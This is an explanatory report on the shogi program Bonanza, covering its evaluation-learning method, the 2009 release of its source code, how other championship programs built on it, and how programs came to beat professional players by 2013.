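# The open release of the Bonanza shogi program and the rise of computer shogi

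## What was Bonanza, and how did it learn to judge a shogi position?

Bonanza is a program that plays shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Kunihito Hoki, a chemist, wrote it in his spare time and released it free online in June 2005. Eleven months later it won the World Computer Shogi Championship, the Computer Shogi Association's yearly tournament, on its first entry. Its main novelty was its method of learning to judge positions from recorded professional games. Other programmers adopted the method, and Hoki published the source code in January 2009. By 2013, several programs had beaten active professionals.

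Until then shogi programs had trailed far behind chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, while shogi programs before Bonanza reached amateur level at best, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017), an economist's study of three game-playing programs. Much of the gap comes from one rule. A player who captures a piece in shogi can later put it back on the board as their own, a move called a drop. As a result, positions offer more legal moves, games last longer, and a count of the pieces is a weaker guide to who is winning, according to *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search* (Hoki and Kaneko, 2014). In the game records used in that paper, a shogi position offered on average about 82 legal alternatives to the move played, compared with about 27 for a chess position. Chess programs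 can also look up endgames with few pieces in databases of solved positions, but shogi has no such endgames because captured pieces keep returning to the board.

### How a game program chooses a move

Minimax search looks ahead through moves and replies on the assumption that each side picks its best move. Kaneko (金子, 2009), a developer of the program GPS Shogi, gives an example in the survey *最近のコンピュータ将棋の技術背景と GPS将棋*. One move leads to a certain draw, and another lets the opponent choose between a reply that wins for the opponent and one that loses. Minimax search assumes the opponent will choose the winning reply, so it values the second move as a loss and takes the draw.

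A search almost never reaches the end of a game, so the program uses an evaluation function to score the unfinished positions where it stops. The score indicates which side stands better and by how much. One of Kaneko's examples is 100 times the number of one's own pawns plus 400 times the number of one's other pieces, where 100 and 400 are the weights. Even this function is enough to make a program capture pieces. Every real evaluation function makes mistakes, so a program usually plays better the further it looks ahead before applying one.

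Programmers measure playing strength in rating points. A player who leads by D points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the games, which is about 64% for a 100-point lead and about 91% for a 400-point lead.

Before 2005, shogi programmers set the weights by hand. Tsuruoka (鶴岡, 2010), a developer of Gekisashi, recalls in *選手権優勝記*, a memoir of the 2010 championship, that this tuning took up a large share of development work. It was much harder to put a number on how well pieces worked together than to count them. A human pupil understands the advice to keep the king out of danger, but as Kaneko puts it, a programmer had to specify that danger means, say, an enemy silver general two squares in front of the king, and that this is as bad as losing 2.7 pawns.

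The search relied on shogi knowledge too. Most strong programs discarded unpromising moves in advance. *Game-tree Search Algorithm based on Realization Probability* (Tsuruoka, Yokoyama and Chikayama, 2002) says that brute-force search could hardly reach the top level in a game with so many legal moves.

### A chemist's program

Hoki came from outside this field. In 2005 he was at the University of Toronto, where he specialised in computer simulation. In *ゲームプログラミング コンピュータが将棋を指す仕組み*, a talk on how computers play shogi, Hoki (保木, 2008) said that he hardly knew how to play the game. According to a timeline in his slides *ゲーム木探索の最適制御*, he came across the literature on computer chess in the summer of 2004 and decided to write a shogi program with full-width search. The following winter he applied the mathematics from his work on controlling chemical reactions to the evaluation of positions. Optimal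 control theory looks for the course of action that minimises or maximises some quantity, and the slides give the examples of minimising a rocket's fuel use and feeding fish in a pond. Hoki treated the search as the process to be controlled and the weights as the controls.

Full-width search examines every legal move instead of using shogi knowledge to discard some in advance. Bonanza came close to this, ignoring a few odd moves, such as declining to promote a rook, and searching deeper after checks. General-purpose shortcuts from computer chess made the search fast enough to be practical. In null-move pruning, the program has a player pass, and if a brief search shows that the position is still good enough for that player, it searches no further there. Futility pruning skips moves near the end of a line when even an optimistic gain would leave the score too low. Shogi programmers had considered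 futility pruning ineffective in their game until Bonanza did well with it, according to a grant report in KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants. The chess version allows for the largest possible positional gain, which in shogi is so large that the rule excludes very few moves, so Hoki used a tighter limit based on how much a single move normally changes the evaluation. He estimated that each extra move of depth multiplied the thinking time by about three in the opening and five in the endgame. Plain minimax search would multiply it by about 80.

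One position in the slides shows how Bonanza's search differed from human thinking. Professionals had concentrated on three candidate moves. Bonanza searched about 100 million positions and spent 43% of its effort on a rook move that was not among the three, but then chose one of the three.

Bonanza won the 2006 championship after starting in the first preliminary round of a field of 43, finishing ahead of established programs such as YSS and KCC Shogi. In *Bonanza vs 竜王*, an article for an optics journal, the engineer Yamashita (2007) reported a common view that its balanced, oddly human style had helped; older programs were known for strong endgames and weak openings. Bonanza's search and learned evaluation were both new to shogi, so the win alone does not show how much each contributed.

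### The Bonanza method

When Hoki (2006) described the learning procedure that November, in *Optimal control of minimax search results to learn positional evaluation* (2006), he had moved to the chemistry department of Tohoku University. The Bonanza method sets the weights so that, after a shallow search, the program prefers the moves that professionals chose. It works as a loop:

1. Take a position from a professional game. The professional played one of the legal moves and turned down the rest.
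2. After every legal move, run a shallow search: typically one move deep, followed by captures and other forcing moves until the position calms down.
3. Take the position at the end of the best line that each search finds, and score it with the current weights.
4. Compare the scores. Each move that the professional turned down adds a loss, close to 0 if it scores far below the professional's move and close to 1 if it scores far above.
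5. Add up the losses over all positions, change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and begin again.

In the notation of Hoki and Kaneko, slightly simplified, the total is

J(w) = Σₚ Σₘ T( s(p, m₀) − s(p, m) ),  with  T(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(a·x)).

Here w stands for the weights, p runs over the training positions, m₀ is the professional's move and m runs over the other legal moves. The score s(p, m) is what the shallow search returns after move m, seen from the side of the player who made it. T is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and a sets how steep it is. If a is very large, T turns into a step, and J counts the moves that the program wrongly ranks level with or above the professional's. Hoki wanted to reduce that count, but he used a smooth curve because a step is flat on both sides and doesn't show which way to adjust a weight. He warns in his slides that if the curve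 is too steep, J becomes jagged and few comparisons contribute, and that if it is too gentle, training goes on making good moves look better and bad ones worse without changing what the program plays. The curve's exact shape may matter less than its steepness, since Kaneko saw no marked difference when he tried other loss functions in GPS Shogi.

In an invented example, a position has three legal moves and a is 0.01. Each move the professional rejected adds a penalty of 1/(1 + exp(−d/100)), where d is its score minus the score of the professional's move. The professional's move scores 120, and the others score 150 and −300. The move at 150 has d = 30 and a penalty of 0.574, while the move at −300 has d = −420 and a penalty of 0.015, for a total of about 0.59. Suppose an update raises the professional's move to 160, lowers the close alternative to 130 and leaves the poor move at −300. The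 penalties fall to 0.426 and 0.010, a total of about 0.44, and the program now picks the professional's move. The close alternative accounted for nearly all of the adjustment because the penalty curve was about 17 times steeper there than at the poor move. The update raises the weights of features that appear at the end of the professional's line but not at the end of the alternative's, and lowers the weights in the opposite case. Features common to both cancel out.

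Kaneko singles out the choice of position in step 3 as a major reason for Bonanza's success. Immediately after a move, the board may be in the middle of an exchange. Taking a pawn with a rook looks like a gain until the opponent takes the rook, and an evaluation function trained on such positions would have to learn tactics that the search can work out. Comparing the positions at the ends of the lines means the function only has to judge quiet positions, as it does in a real game.

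Searching before comparing positions made the optimisation much harder. Tsuruoka explains that comparing positions directly after the move is ordinary supervised learning, and with a suitable loss it has a single minimum that standard methods find. With a search in between, a change in the weights can change which line is best, and therefore which positions are compared. Hoki and Kaneko mapped the effect for two piece values at a time. With a silver general fixed at 477, the loss bends sharply where the bishop's value passes 477, because below that point capturing the silver gains more than capturing the bishop and many searches switch lines. They proved that the value a fixed search tree returns is continuous in the weights. However, it is not smooth everywhere, and the loss built on it has several local minima.

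Hoki dealt with this by temporarily treating the lines as fixed, computing the slope at their end positions, taking a small step and then searching again. Each step moves every weight up or down by the same amount. Hoki and Kaneko found that the slopes for common and rare features differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, so steps proportional to the slope would hardly change the weights of rare features.

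Two additions kept the procedure stable. Hoki held the sum of the piece values constant, because multiplying all weights by the same number does not change which move ranks highest, so the scale can drift. In a test without any restraint, the value of a pawn kept rising. He also penalised large weights to stop the program from memorising its training games. In the 2014 experiments on the largest evaluation function, training without the penalty kept improving agreement with the training games, but agreement with unseen games worsened after about 50 rounds. With the penalty, 96.3% of the weights ended at zero.

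The method could still undervalue pieces that professionals sacrificed. When a professional gives up a rook for an attack that succeeds many moves later, a shallow search does not look far enough ahead to find the benefit, so the method lowers the value it gives rooks. Tsuruoka mentions both this problem and the long training time, which people in the field put at two weeks to three months per run.

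### Features and data

The version that won in 2006 had a little over 10,000 weights. They covered the values of the pieces, the positions of the king and pieces near it, the freedom of rooks and bishops to move, pins and several other concepts that a shogi player would recognise. Later versions replaced most of this with something cruder and far larger. They give a weight to each possible arrangement of up to three pieces, at least one of them a king, and add up the weights of all the arrangements present on the board. Nobody has to define danger to the king any more; if a certain attacker on a certain square tends to be bad for a king on another, the weight for that arrangement can pick it up. Hoki and Kaneko give these counts:

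| Feature | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Value of each type of piece | 13 |
| One king and one other piece | 60,876 |
| Both kings and one other piece | 2,425,950 |
| One king and two other pieces | 44,222,454 |

At most about 2,800 of these features occur in any one position, so the program can still evaluate quickly.

The table adds up to 46.7 million, which fits the figure of 50 million given both by Hoki (保木, 2012) in *数値最適化手法のコンピュータ将棋への応用* and by Igami. Kaneko wrote in 2009 that version 4 had nearly 200 million. He did not show how he counted, but the two figures probably describe much the same table. Hoki and Kaneko merge left-right mirror images and count each pair of pieces once. Without these two reductions, 81 king squares and 1,476 possible states for each of the two other pieces give 81 × 1,476 × 1,476, or about 176 million.

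The training data changed as well. For the early version, Hoki used 30,000 professional games and 30,000 from the internet site Shogi Club 24. He included the online games mainly to cover rare positions in which a king has entered the enemy camp, but later dropped them because, according to Igami, they weakened the program's play. The 2014 paper uses 48,566 games from well-known tournaments, more than 30,000 of them between professionals at normal time limits, and sets 1,000 aside for testing. The rest yielded about 4.5 million positions and 368 million comparisons between a chosen move and an alternative. Training on them for 200 rounds took a week on one workstation.

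Hoki and Kaneko also trained the same evaluation function on amateur games from Shogi Club 24. It won between 33% and 43% of its games against the version trained on professional games, and did worst when trained on the weakest players' games. The amateurs had played at 30 seconds a move, which may explain part of the difference. Even the best version, searching shallowly, picked the expert's move in only 37% of the test positions. That was enough because weights learned with a shallow search also worked in a deeper one. At each added move of search depth, up to eight, the program won about 80% or more of its games against a copy of itself searching one move less deeply.

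### Earlier attempts at learning

Well before 2005, programs for other games had learned to evaluate positions. In Othello, Michael Buro's Logistello fitted its weights to the final difference in discs, and in backgammon, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon adjusted each evaluation towards the one that followed it. Neither approach worked as well in shogi. An Othello game ends with a score between −64 and +64, whereas a shogi game ends in a win, a loss or occasionally a draw, and material no longer matters once there is a forced mate. Kaneko reports that fitting to outcomes failed in shogi, and that TD-Gammon's approach had produced sensible values for pieces but not for anything as complex as a castle, the defensive formation around a king. Learning from professionals' moves avoids this difficulty because it requires only a ranking of positions, not a correct score for each one.

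Chess researchers had tried that idea before Hoki. A member of the team behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, compared positions at the ends of searched lines much as Hoki did. But he used least squares, which required him to specify how far apart each pair of scores should be, and he had no penalty against memorising. People still set most of Deep Blue's weights by hand. In 2001 Tesauro published a method called comparison training, which was closer to Hoki's. It used both a search and a sigmoid to tune fewer than 200 weights. Hoki and Kaneko describe their method as an extension of Tesauro's.

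They also compared the Bonanza method with comparison training by using each to train the same 60,889 weights. The resulting programs played a 2008 version of GPS Shogi, whose weights were mostly set by hand. The program trained with the Bonanza method won up to 59.4% of its games, and the one trained with comparison training won at most 19.5%, a gap of about 300 rating points. The testers had invented the Bonanza method themselves, but they gave comparison training the best of five step sizes. In 2006, Hoki claimed only that, to his knowledge, the Bonanza method was the first automatic learning method for chess-like games that was good enough for practical use. Tsuruoka, a rival, also credits him with this.

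Shogi programmers had also used machine learning, in parts of their programs other than the evaluation function. Igami reports that Kaneko dates his first use of it in GPS Shogi to 2003, and that Tsuruoka dates his use of logistic regression in Gekisashi to 2004. GPS Shogi learned how to arrange its pieces in the opening, according to Hoki's slides. Gekisashi learned how likely a professional was to play each move, and searched the likelier moves more deeply. After Bonanza's title, GPS Shogi kept its hand-made evaluation function until 2008 and Gekisashi kept its own until 2009.

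## What was released in 2009, and who built on it?

Bonanza's source code became available for download from the Computer Shogi Association's library on 27 January 2009. The blogger takodori wrote in *Source file of the engine of Bonanza became downloadable*, a notice for chess players, that Hoki had never offered it before. Until then, other programmers could play against the free program and read the 2006 paper, but they had to write the learning code themselves. The first public version was 4.0.3, according to a forum post listed on the Chessprogramming wiki, and Hoki released a corrected version six days later.

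*Bonanza Feliz 0.0* (Hoki, 2010), the readme file of a later version, lists what the package held by April 2010. The package had the whole engine, written in C, including the search, the evaluation function and routine parts such as time control and the connection to a tournament server. It also had learning code that let users train an evaluation function on a file of expert games. The data files included the trained weights and an opening book. The readme lists no professional games, so anyone who wanted to repeat the training had to collect their own. At least one other programmer was using Bonanza's weights by the end of March 2009, so they were available by then, either in the source package or with the free program.

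Hoki kept the copyright and gave no warranty. He let people use, change and redistribute the code but banned commercial use without his permission, which makes the terms more restrictive than an open-source licence. Kaneko notes that GPS Shogi's developers had published their code under open-source licences from the start, so Bonanza was not the first shogi program with public code.

In the readme, Hoki called the code "a good starting point" for people who wanted to write shogi programs and offered it as an example of how to implement the Bonanza method. He admitted that parts of it were cryptic and hoped that he or somebody else would document them. Other programmers soon sent him corrections and ideas. Two of them reported four bugs between them, and experiments by a third led him to change how the search decides which moves to examine less deeply. A programmer known as Yaneurao told him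 about a more efficient way to look for short forced mates.

### The championship's library rule

Publication in the association's library also meant that tournament entrants could build Bonanza's code into their own programs. The rules had allowed this for registered code, called a library, since 2005. An entry still needed some originality in its thinking part, the code that chooses moves, and each developer could take part in only one program. According to Takizawa's *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)*, the organisers allowed libraries to make entry easier for newcomers and to let research results accumulate so that computer shogi would advance. They also wanted to motivate people who had worked on only one part of the thinking code, by letting them show it at the tournament. With a library, a programmer who had a new idea about evaluation did not have to write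 a competitive search first.

### One entrant's experience

Grimbergen (2009), in *The 19th CSA World Computer Shogi Championships*, describes how the code affected one entrant, whose program SPEAR had never reached the final. He was tired of adjusting weights by hand in the months before each tournament and wanted to switch to the Bonanza method. He had read Hoki's papers but did not understand the method well enough to program it, and an upcoming job change left him little time. After the entry deadline, he was still thinking of withdrawing.

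Then, in early February, he found the source code. SPEAR and Bonanza worked in much the same way because both broadly followed Crafty, a chess program with public source code. He also found Hoki's code easy to understand. He spent a couple of hours an evening on the learning code and had it working in less than two weeks, which left him more than two months for training.

Grimbergen first trained SPEAR's new evaluation function using features he had designed himself. Even after long runs, the program failed to choose the professional's move in too many positions, and it kept losing to a version of SPEAR that used Bonanza's features. At the end of March he went back to Bonanza's features and trained them further with slightly different settings, which after a few weeks produced a small improvement over the original. He then added some of his own patterns for the defence of the king and let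 the training run until the morning of the tournament. The resulting program was stronger but less his own, and it kept building an anaguma, a castle with the king shut away in a corner, which Grimbergen as a player thought cowardly.

SPEAR won five games and lost four in the second stage, the same score as in the two previous years. The field had become much stronger, so the program had probably improved too.

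Grimbergen had just moved house and had no internet connection at home, so he learned only after the tournament that Hoki had released a new version of Bonanza on 1 May, two days before play began. He put the newer weights into SPEAR and tried it on floodgate, an internet server run by the GPS Shogi team where programs play each other around the clock and are rated. SPEAR's rating rose by more than 100 points.

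This result comes from one program, and machines on floodgate were mostly slower than those at the championship. Still, the new file gave SPEAR a large gain for almost no work, while weeks of Grimbergen's own training had produced only a slight gain. Hoki's trained weights were more useful to him than the means to train new ones. But he also saw that with the newer file, SPEAR would have entered the tournament as basically a Bonanza clone.

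### The 2009 championship

Forty-two programs entered the championship in May 2009, three months after the source release. GPS Shogi won, Otsuki Shogi came second and Monju third, and none of them had finished in the top three before. All four top seeds lost in the first round of the final, and after four rounds the eventual top three were all unbeaten. Bonanza itself came fifth, losing one of its four lost games because of a crash, and the previous year's champion, Gekisashi, came sixth. Kaneko wrote that the entrants' hardware had hardly changed since 2008, so he gave most of the credit to better software.

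Most of that improvement did not come from the released code. Grimbergen reports that all five top programs benefited from the Bonanza method, but that only a few entrants had used Hoki's code and only Monju used all of it. He adds that most programmers seemed to take some pride in not even reading it. The method had been public since 2006, and several teams had written their own versions. Teams had also tried it in two established programs, Gekisashi and YSS, without improving them.

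GPS Shogi used the method with its own features. Its evaluation function had about 3 million weights, about 800,000 of them nonzero, while Kaneko put the figure for Bonanza at nearly 200 million. Many of GPS Shogi's features were closer to human concepts, such as the number of attacking pieces in the 25 squares around a king. The team trained separate functions for the opening, middlegame and endgame, which the program blended as the game went on. Testing a new feature took a day or two, because the team had to retrain all the weights and then play the new version against the old.

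Monju's team ran six copies of Bonanza on three machines. They changed the weights in each copy by small random amounts, let each copy choose a move, and played the move with the most votes. Takizawa, in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5A)*, describes Monju as the first program built this way. In tests it won about 58% of its games against the original Bonanza, a lead of roughly 56 rating points. The original won when the two met in the final, but it ran on eight processors, while each of Monju's copies ran on four. Monju went on to beat GPS Shogi in the last round.

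Hoki had advised Monju's team in the weeks before the tournament. That November, Obata, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), including Hoki, published a paper on the voting method. They reported that it also worked with different programs, and that linking several strong programs produced a stronger one. By April 2010, Hoki had added a command to Bonanza for connecting copies in this way.

### Use of the library from 2011 to 2015

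Grimbergen predicted that many more programs would use at least part of the code the next year and that Bonanza would become the standard on which others built. Takizawa's counts show a slower spread:

| Championship | All entrants | Entrants using the Bonanza library | Of these, finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 37 | 5 | 2 |
| 2012 | 42 | 7 | 1 |
| 2013 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| 2014 | 38 | 10 | 2 |
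| 2015 | 39 | 10 | 2 |

The share rose from about one entrant in seven to one in four, and no other library had more than two users in any of these years. The counts appear to include Hoki's entry, Bonanza, which took part every year until 2014. If so, the number of other people's programs using the library rose from four in 2011 to ten in 2015. Bonanza reached the eight-program final in 2011, 2013 and 2014, which would leave only one other program using the library among the finalists in each of those years.

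GPS Shogi's code was also public, but almost no other entrants used it. Kaneko had pointed out a likely reason in 2009. Bonanza's features depend only on the types and positions of pieces, so they are fairly easy to add to another program. GPS Shogi's features also require the program to work out quickly, after every move, which squares and pieces have come under attack or stopped being attacked. A program that can't already do this would need extensive changes.

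The association also limited how many programs sharing a library could advance. In 2011, two could pass the first stage and one the second. The limit does not appear to have excluded any program that year, since the ten that advanced from the first stage were the top ten in the standings and the five that advanced from the second were the top five. Bonanza and Bonkras, a program derived from it, both passed the second stage, so the limit apparently did not count the library author's own entry. In 2015, two programs using the library reached the final even though Hoki did not take part, which suggests that the limit had been relaxed by then. In the earlier years, it could still have discouraged people from entering programs built on Bonanza.

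Takizawa has no doubt that the library system let in developers with a variety of ideas and raised the standard of play sharply and quickly, though he thinks it took away the fun of building everything by hand. However, the number of programs taking part did not rise after the source release, staying between 37 and 43 every year from 2006 to 2015. New developers may have replaced people who left, or existing entrants may have switched to the library.

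### Later open programs

In the following years, developers increasingly shared separate parts that could work together. Apery, the 2014 champion, had an evaluation function that people could run with another program's search. Elmo, the 2017 champion, consisted of an evaluation function and an opening book designed for use with somebody else's search. It used the search from YaneuraOu, a program by Motohiro Isozaki, whom Hoki had credited as Yaneurao in 2010. Other organisers also accepted the practice. Dwango's *第3回 将棋電王トーナメント ルール* (2015), the rules of a separate tournament for programs, provided for a list of permitted libraries.

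Isozaki adapted YaneuraOu's search from Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and registered YaneuraOu as a championship library in 2016, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *YaneuraOu* page. He published it under version 3 of the GPL, a licence that allows commercial use but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source on the same terms. YaneuraOu won the championship in 2019, and 16 of the other 55 entrants, including the runner-up and the third-placed program, listed it as a library. Bonanza's library never had more than ten users in the years Takizawa counted.

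The association loosened its rules in 2020. Entrants may now use other people's programs and data, published or not, if the owner permits it explicitly or tacitly. They need no permission to use other people's learning code and training data, or to generate training data with other people's programs. The main developer must still have made some explicit technical contribution to the thinking part. The organisers cancelled that year's championship because of COVID-19 and held an online tournament under the same rules. *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May, 2020)* (Takizawa, 2021) reports that 53 teams took part the next year. The field had already reached 56 teams in 2018 and 2019, so the looser rules do not explain its size.

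In 2018 Yu Nasu, a member of the team behind the program Tanu-King, presented NNUE, a small neural network that serves as an evaluation function and has since been used beyond shogi. *将棋AIの進化と最前線*, a set of 2025 slides by the leading developers Shiba (芝) and Noda (野田), explains how it works. The network has one input for each combination of a king's square with the type and position of one other piece, which makes 81 × 1,548, or 125,388 inputs. Bonanza also had weights for such pairs, but it only added them up. NNUE passes its inputs through about three small layers, so it can also learn how the pairs affect one another. Most moves change only a few inputs, so the program can update the first layer's sums by adding and subtracting the differences instead of recomputing them. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor during a deep search. According to the Chessprogramming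 wiki, NNUE also has fewer weights than Bonanza's tables of three-piece arrangements and should therefore need less training.

In 2020, programmers ported NNUE, an evaluation function from shogi, to the chess engine Stockfish. Shogi programmers had earlier borrowed their search from chess. Isozaki had predicted in 2019 that NNUE would add 100 to 200 rating points, and he later wrote in the YaneuraOu blog post *3 technologies in shogi AI that could be used for chess AI* that his prediction had been correct.

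By 2025, the strongest shogi programs were of two kinds. YaneuraOu, Suisho and tanuki- search quickly on ordinary processors with NNUE, while dlshogi runs a much larger network on graphics processors and searches fewer positions but evaluates each one more accurately. Shiba and Noda describe how developers use the second kind to improve the first. A fast program plays against itself, and the large network estimates the chance of winning in each position. The developers then convert these estimates into scores and train NNUE on them. The 2020 rules allow an entrant to do this with somebody else's network without asking permission.

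Developers also explain their methods in documents that accompany their tournament entries, and Shiba and Noda cite such documents from seven teams. They do not say which teams release their latest weights or opening books. The 2020 rules do not require anyone to publish these, and the rules let a team use another's private program with its owner's consent, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the leading teams of 2025 and 2026 keep private.

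## How did programs come to beat professionals by 2013?

Programmers met every year at the championship, but they had few chances to test their programs against professionals. From 2006 to 2010, the Japan Shogi Association, the professionals' organisation, banned its players from facing programs in public, according to *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5)* (Takizawa, 2019). Two important games still took place, in 2007 and 2010.

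### Bonanza against Watanabe, 2007

On 21 March 2007, Bonanza played Akira Watanabe, who held the Ryūō, one of the two most prestigious titles in shogi. Each side had two hours, then one minute a move, and Bonanza ran on a single computer with eight processor cores. Observers had expected it to struggle, but Kaneko and Tanaka (2013), two of GPS Shogi's developers, recall in *多数の計算機を活用したゲーム木探索技術の進歩* that the game was a good contest until Bonanza missed a danger near the end.

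Watanabe won, but according to Igami, Watanabe later regretted agreeing to play because he felt he had run a real risk of losing. The game earned Bonanza recognition as a second dan in the shōreikai, the association's school for aspiring professionals. Members turn professional at fourth dan, two grades higher.

Over the next few years, the programs mostly played strong amateurs. The programs that won the championship in 2006 and 2007 both lost exhibition games to Yukio Kato, a leading amateur. In May 2008, with 15 minutes a side, Tanase Shogi beat Kato, and Gekisashi beat the Amateur Meijin, Toru Shimizugami. A professional who was commentating said that he and his colleagues would have to play the programs next. That November, with an hour a side, Gekisashi beat Shimizugami again, but Tanase Shogi lost to Kato. All these games came before the source release, and Gekisashi was still using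 its hand-made evaluation function.

### Four programs against Shimizu, 2010

The Information Processing Society of Japan marked its fiftieth anniversary by challenging the professionals. On 11 October 2010, its system Akara 2010 played Ichiyo Shimizu, a women's professional and title holder, at the University of Tokyo. Each side had three hours, then one minute per move.

Akara combined Gekisashi, GPS Shogi, Bonanza and YSS. Each program chose a move independently, and a weighted vote decided among them, much as Monju had done with copies of Bonanza. *清水女流王将 vs あから２０１０* (2011), an analysis of the programs' logs, describes four different playing styles and frequent disagreement over the next move. The system ran on 169 computers, but they may have mattered less than one might expect. Kaneko and Tanaka write that the GPS cluster's vote carried little weight because nobody was sure how much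 the extra machines helped.

Akara won in 86 moves. Women's professionals form a separate class in shogi, so the game did not show whether a program could beat one of the association's regular professionals. Takizawa thinks programs had probably reached the strength of an average professional by then, but there were hardly any public games to show it.

### Bonkras against Yonenaga, 2012

The next match came about because Kunio Yonenaga, the association's president and a retired champion, watched the 2011 championship and offered to play the winner without a handicap. The winner was Bonkras, written by Eiki Ito of Fujitsu Laboratories. Bonkras and Bonanza had both finished with five wins and two losses, and Bonkras won the title on tiebreak.

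Bonkras was built on Bonanza's code. In 2009 Ito ran it on an FPGA, a chip that a developer can rewire for a particular task, and finished sixteenth. The following year he moved to an ordinary PC and registered the Bonanza library, as the *WCSC20 Participant List* records. Bonkras then won every game in the second stage and came fourth in the final. Ito changed both the hardware and the code, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the library alone.

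Yonenaga prepared with a PC on which Ito had installed the program, and he got advice from Hoki. The players had already drawn for the first move, so Yonenaga knew he would go second. According to Takizawa, Hoki told Yonenaga that Bonanza-family programs behaved strangely if he began by moving his king one square diagonally forward, towards his own rook. Players normally keep the king away from the rook. Yonenaga tried the move in a public practice game in December 2011 and lost, but kept to the plan.

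The match took place on 14 January 2012, with three hours a side. Bonkras ran on six server blades and examined about 18 million positions a second. Yonenaga played the king move and long seemed to be holding back the program's attack, but Bonkras broke through and won in 113 moves, as Fujitsu (2012) announced two days later.

Hoki's tip shows a drawback of shared code. A programmer who builds on another program can inherit its weaknesses along with its strengths, so a trick that beats one program may work against others built on the same code. In this case, the weakness may come from the training. Most of Bonanza's weights depend on where the kings stand, and professionals hardly ever start with this king move, so the program would have learned little from their games about the positions that follow. If so, a separately written program that used similar features and learned from similar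 games could have the same weakness. Yonenaga lost both games despite this weakness in the program.

### The five games of 2013

After his defeat, Yonenaga announced that the next Denō-sen would match five professionals against the top five programs of the 2012 championship. Each side had four hours and then one minute per move, and neither side received a handicap.

| Date in 2013 | Professional | Program and its 2012 place | Program's hardware | Result |
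|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Kōru Abe | Shueso (5th) | 2 processors | Abe won |
| 30 March | Shin'ichi Sato | Ponanza (4th) | 10 processors | Ponanza won |
| 6 April | Kōhei Funae | Tsutsukana (3rd) | 1 processor | Tsutsukana won |
| 13 April | Yasuaki Tsukada | Puella α (2nd) | 3 processors | Draw |
| 20 April | Hiroyuki Miura | GPS Shogi (1st) | 679 computers | GPS Shogi won |

The Japan Times' *Computer beats active shogi pro for first time* (2013) reported that Sato had the upper hand until the middle of his game, when he began to make mistakes. Ponanza's win was the first by a program over an active professional in a public match on even terms. Yonenaga had retired before he lost to Bonkras, and Shimizu was a women's professional. Gekisashi had beaten the active professional Kazuki Kimura in 2005, but Kimura had played without his bishop as a handicap. The association's ban covered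 only public games, so a professional may have lost to a program in private before 2013.

The games also exposed weaknesses in the programs. Tsutsukana appears to have overlooked a forced mate, though it still beat Funae. Puella α had the better position against Tsukada, but both kings escaped into enemy territory, where they are very hard to checkmate, and the game ended in a draw. Programs were known to judge such positions badly.

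### GPS Shogi's 679 computers

Miura was the strongest of the five professionals, ranked second in the top league. GPS Shogi's team borrowed 666 iMacs from student computer rooms at the University of Tokyo during a holiday and added 13 other machines. Together, the computers examined about 250 million positions a second. Kaneko and Tanaka wanted hardware comparable to Deep Blue's, partly so that nobody would think Japanese researchers had considered shogi easier for a computer than chess.

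The difficulty was dividing the work among computers connected by a fairly slow network. One computer kept a tree of likely continuations and gave each of the others a position in it to search. It assigned many computers to promising moves and a single computer to all the remaining moves from a position. When a player moved, the computers working on lines that could no longer occur were given new positions deeper in the tree. The rest kept their results and continued searching, so a line that the program had predicted correctly was searched over several turns.

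Before the match, one of the developers had estimated that the extra computers would let the program look about four moves further ahead, and the logs showed an average gain of 3.97. Spreading 700 computers evenly over the 80 or so legal moves in a typical position would have added only about one and a half moves. The method depended on guessing the course of the game, and the guesses were sometimes wrong. At move 55, Miura thought for 29 minutes and advanced a gold general, a move that none of the computers had been examining.

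GPS Shogi won in 102 moves. Professionals told the team that Miura had not lost through any one bad move, and that the program had built its advantage gradually.

The program used a search adapted from the chess program Stockfish. In 2012 the team had published gpsfish, which combined Stockfish's search with the rules of shogi and the team's own evaluation function. The developers meant to move the best parts of gpsfish into the older GPS Shogi before the match but ran out of time, so they worked on gpsfish instead. It tended to miss mates and overrate its position late in the game. The team attributed this to drops, which add to the possible moves late in a shogi game. This weakness also came with borrowed code, but the team knew about it and had time to make the program put more emphasis on finding mates. Three of the computers searched only for mates.

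### Where the five programs came from

Championship entrants had to disclose any library they used, under the rules published by Takizawa and Kayama, in *The 21st World Computer Shogi Championship*. Many did so in practice. In the 2012 list, Shibaura Shogi, Apery and two other programs named version 6 of Bonanza. These disclosures, together with what the developers wrote, give the following picture:

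| Program | Released Bonanza code | Bonanza method |
|---|---|---|
| Puella α | Almost certainly | Yes, through Bonanza's evaluation function |
| GPS Shogi | No | Yes |
| Ponanza | None registered | Yes |
| Tsutsukana | None registered | Probable |
| Shueso | None registered | Uncertain |

Puella α, the successor to Bonkras, seems to have used the Bonanza library in 2012. Takizawa counts one program in that year's final that used the library, and Bonanza itself had failed to qualify. Takizawa and Kayama's *The 22nd World Computer Shogi Championship Applicant List* shows no library for six of the other finalists, and GPS Shogi named only its own. Ito's team left the library column blank for Puella α, along with most of its entry.

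GPS Shogi's developers had worked on their own program since 2003. Kaneko and Tanaka say that more accurate evaluation functions did much to strengthen shogi programs, and that Hoki's automatic learning played a large part in that. GPS Shogi therefore owed a good deal to Hoki's 2006 paper but contained none of the Bonanza code released in 2009.

It is less clear how much Ponanza took from Bonanza. Igami, drawing on a 2017 book by Ponanza's author, Issei Yamamoto, says Yamamoto named the program in homage to Bonanza and called it a lesser copy. Yamamoto most likely used Hoki's method but wrote his own program around it, rather than copying Bonanza's code. He registered no library from 2010 through 2013, and in 2010 he was writing Ponanza in C#, whereas Bonanza is in C. Igami also says that Ponanza's weights came from professionals' games until 2014.

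Takanori Ichimaru registered no library for Tsutsukana either. Tsutsukana probably copied the Bonanza method, since Igami writes that most later shogi programs did, but the entry lists do not cover learning methods. Shueso had competed before the source release, and Takizawa (2021) describes it as the first championship program to use a neural network, in 2008.

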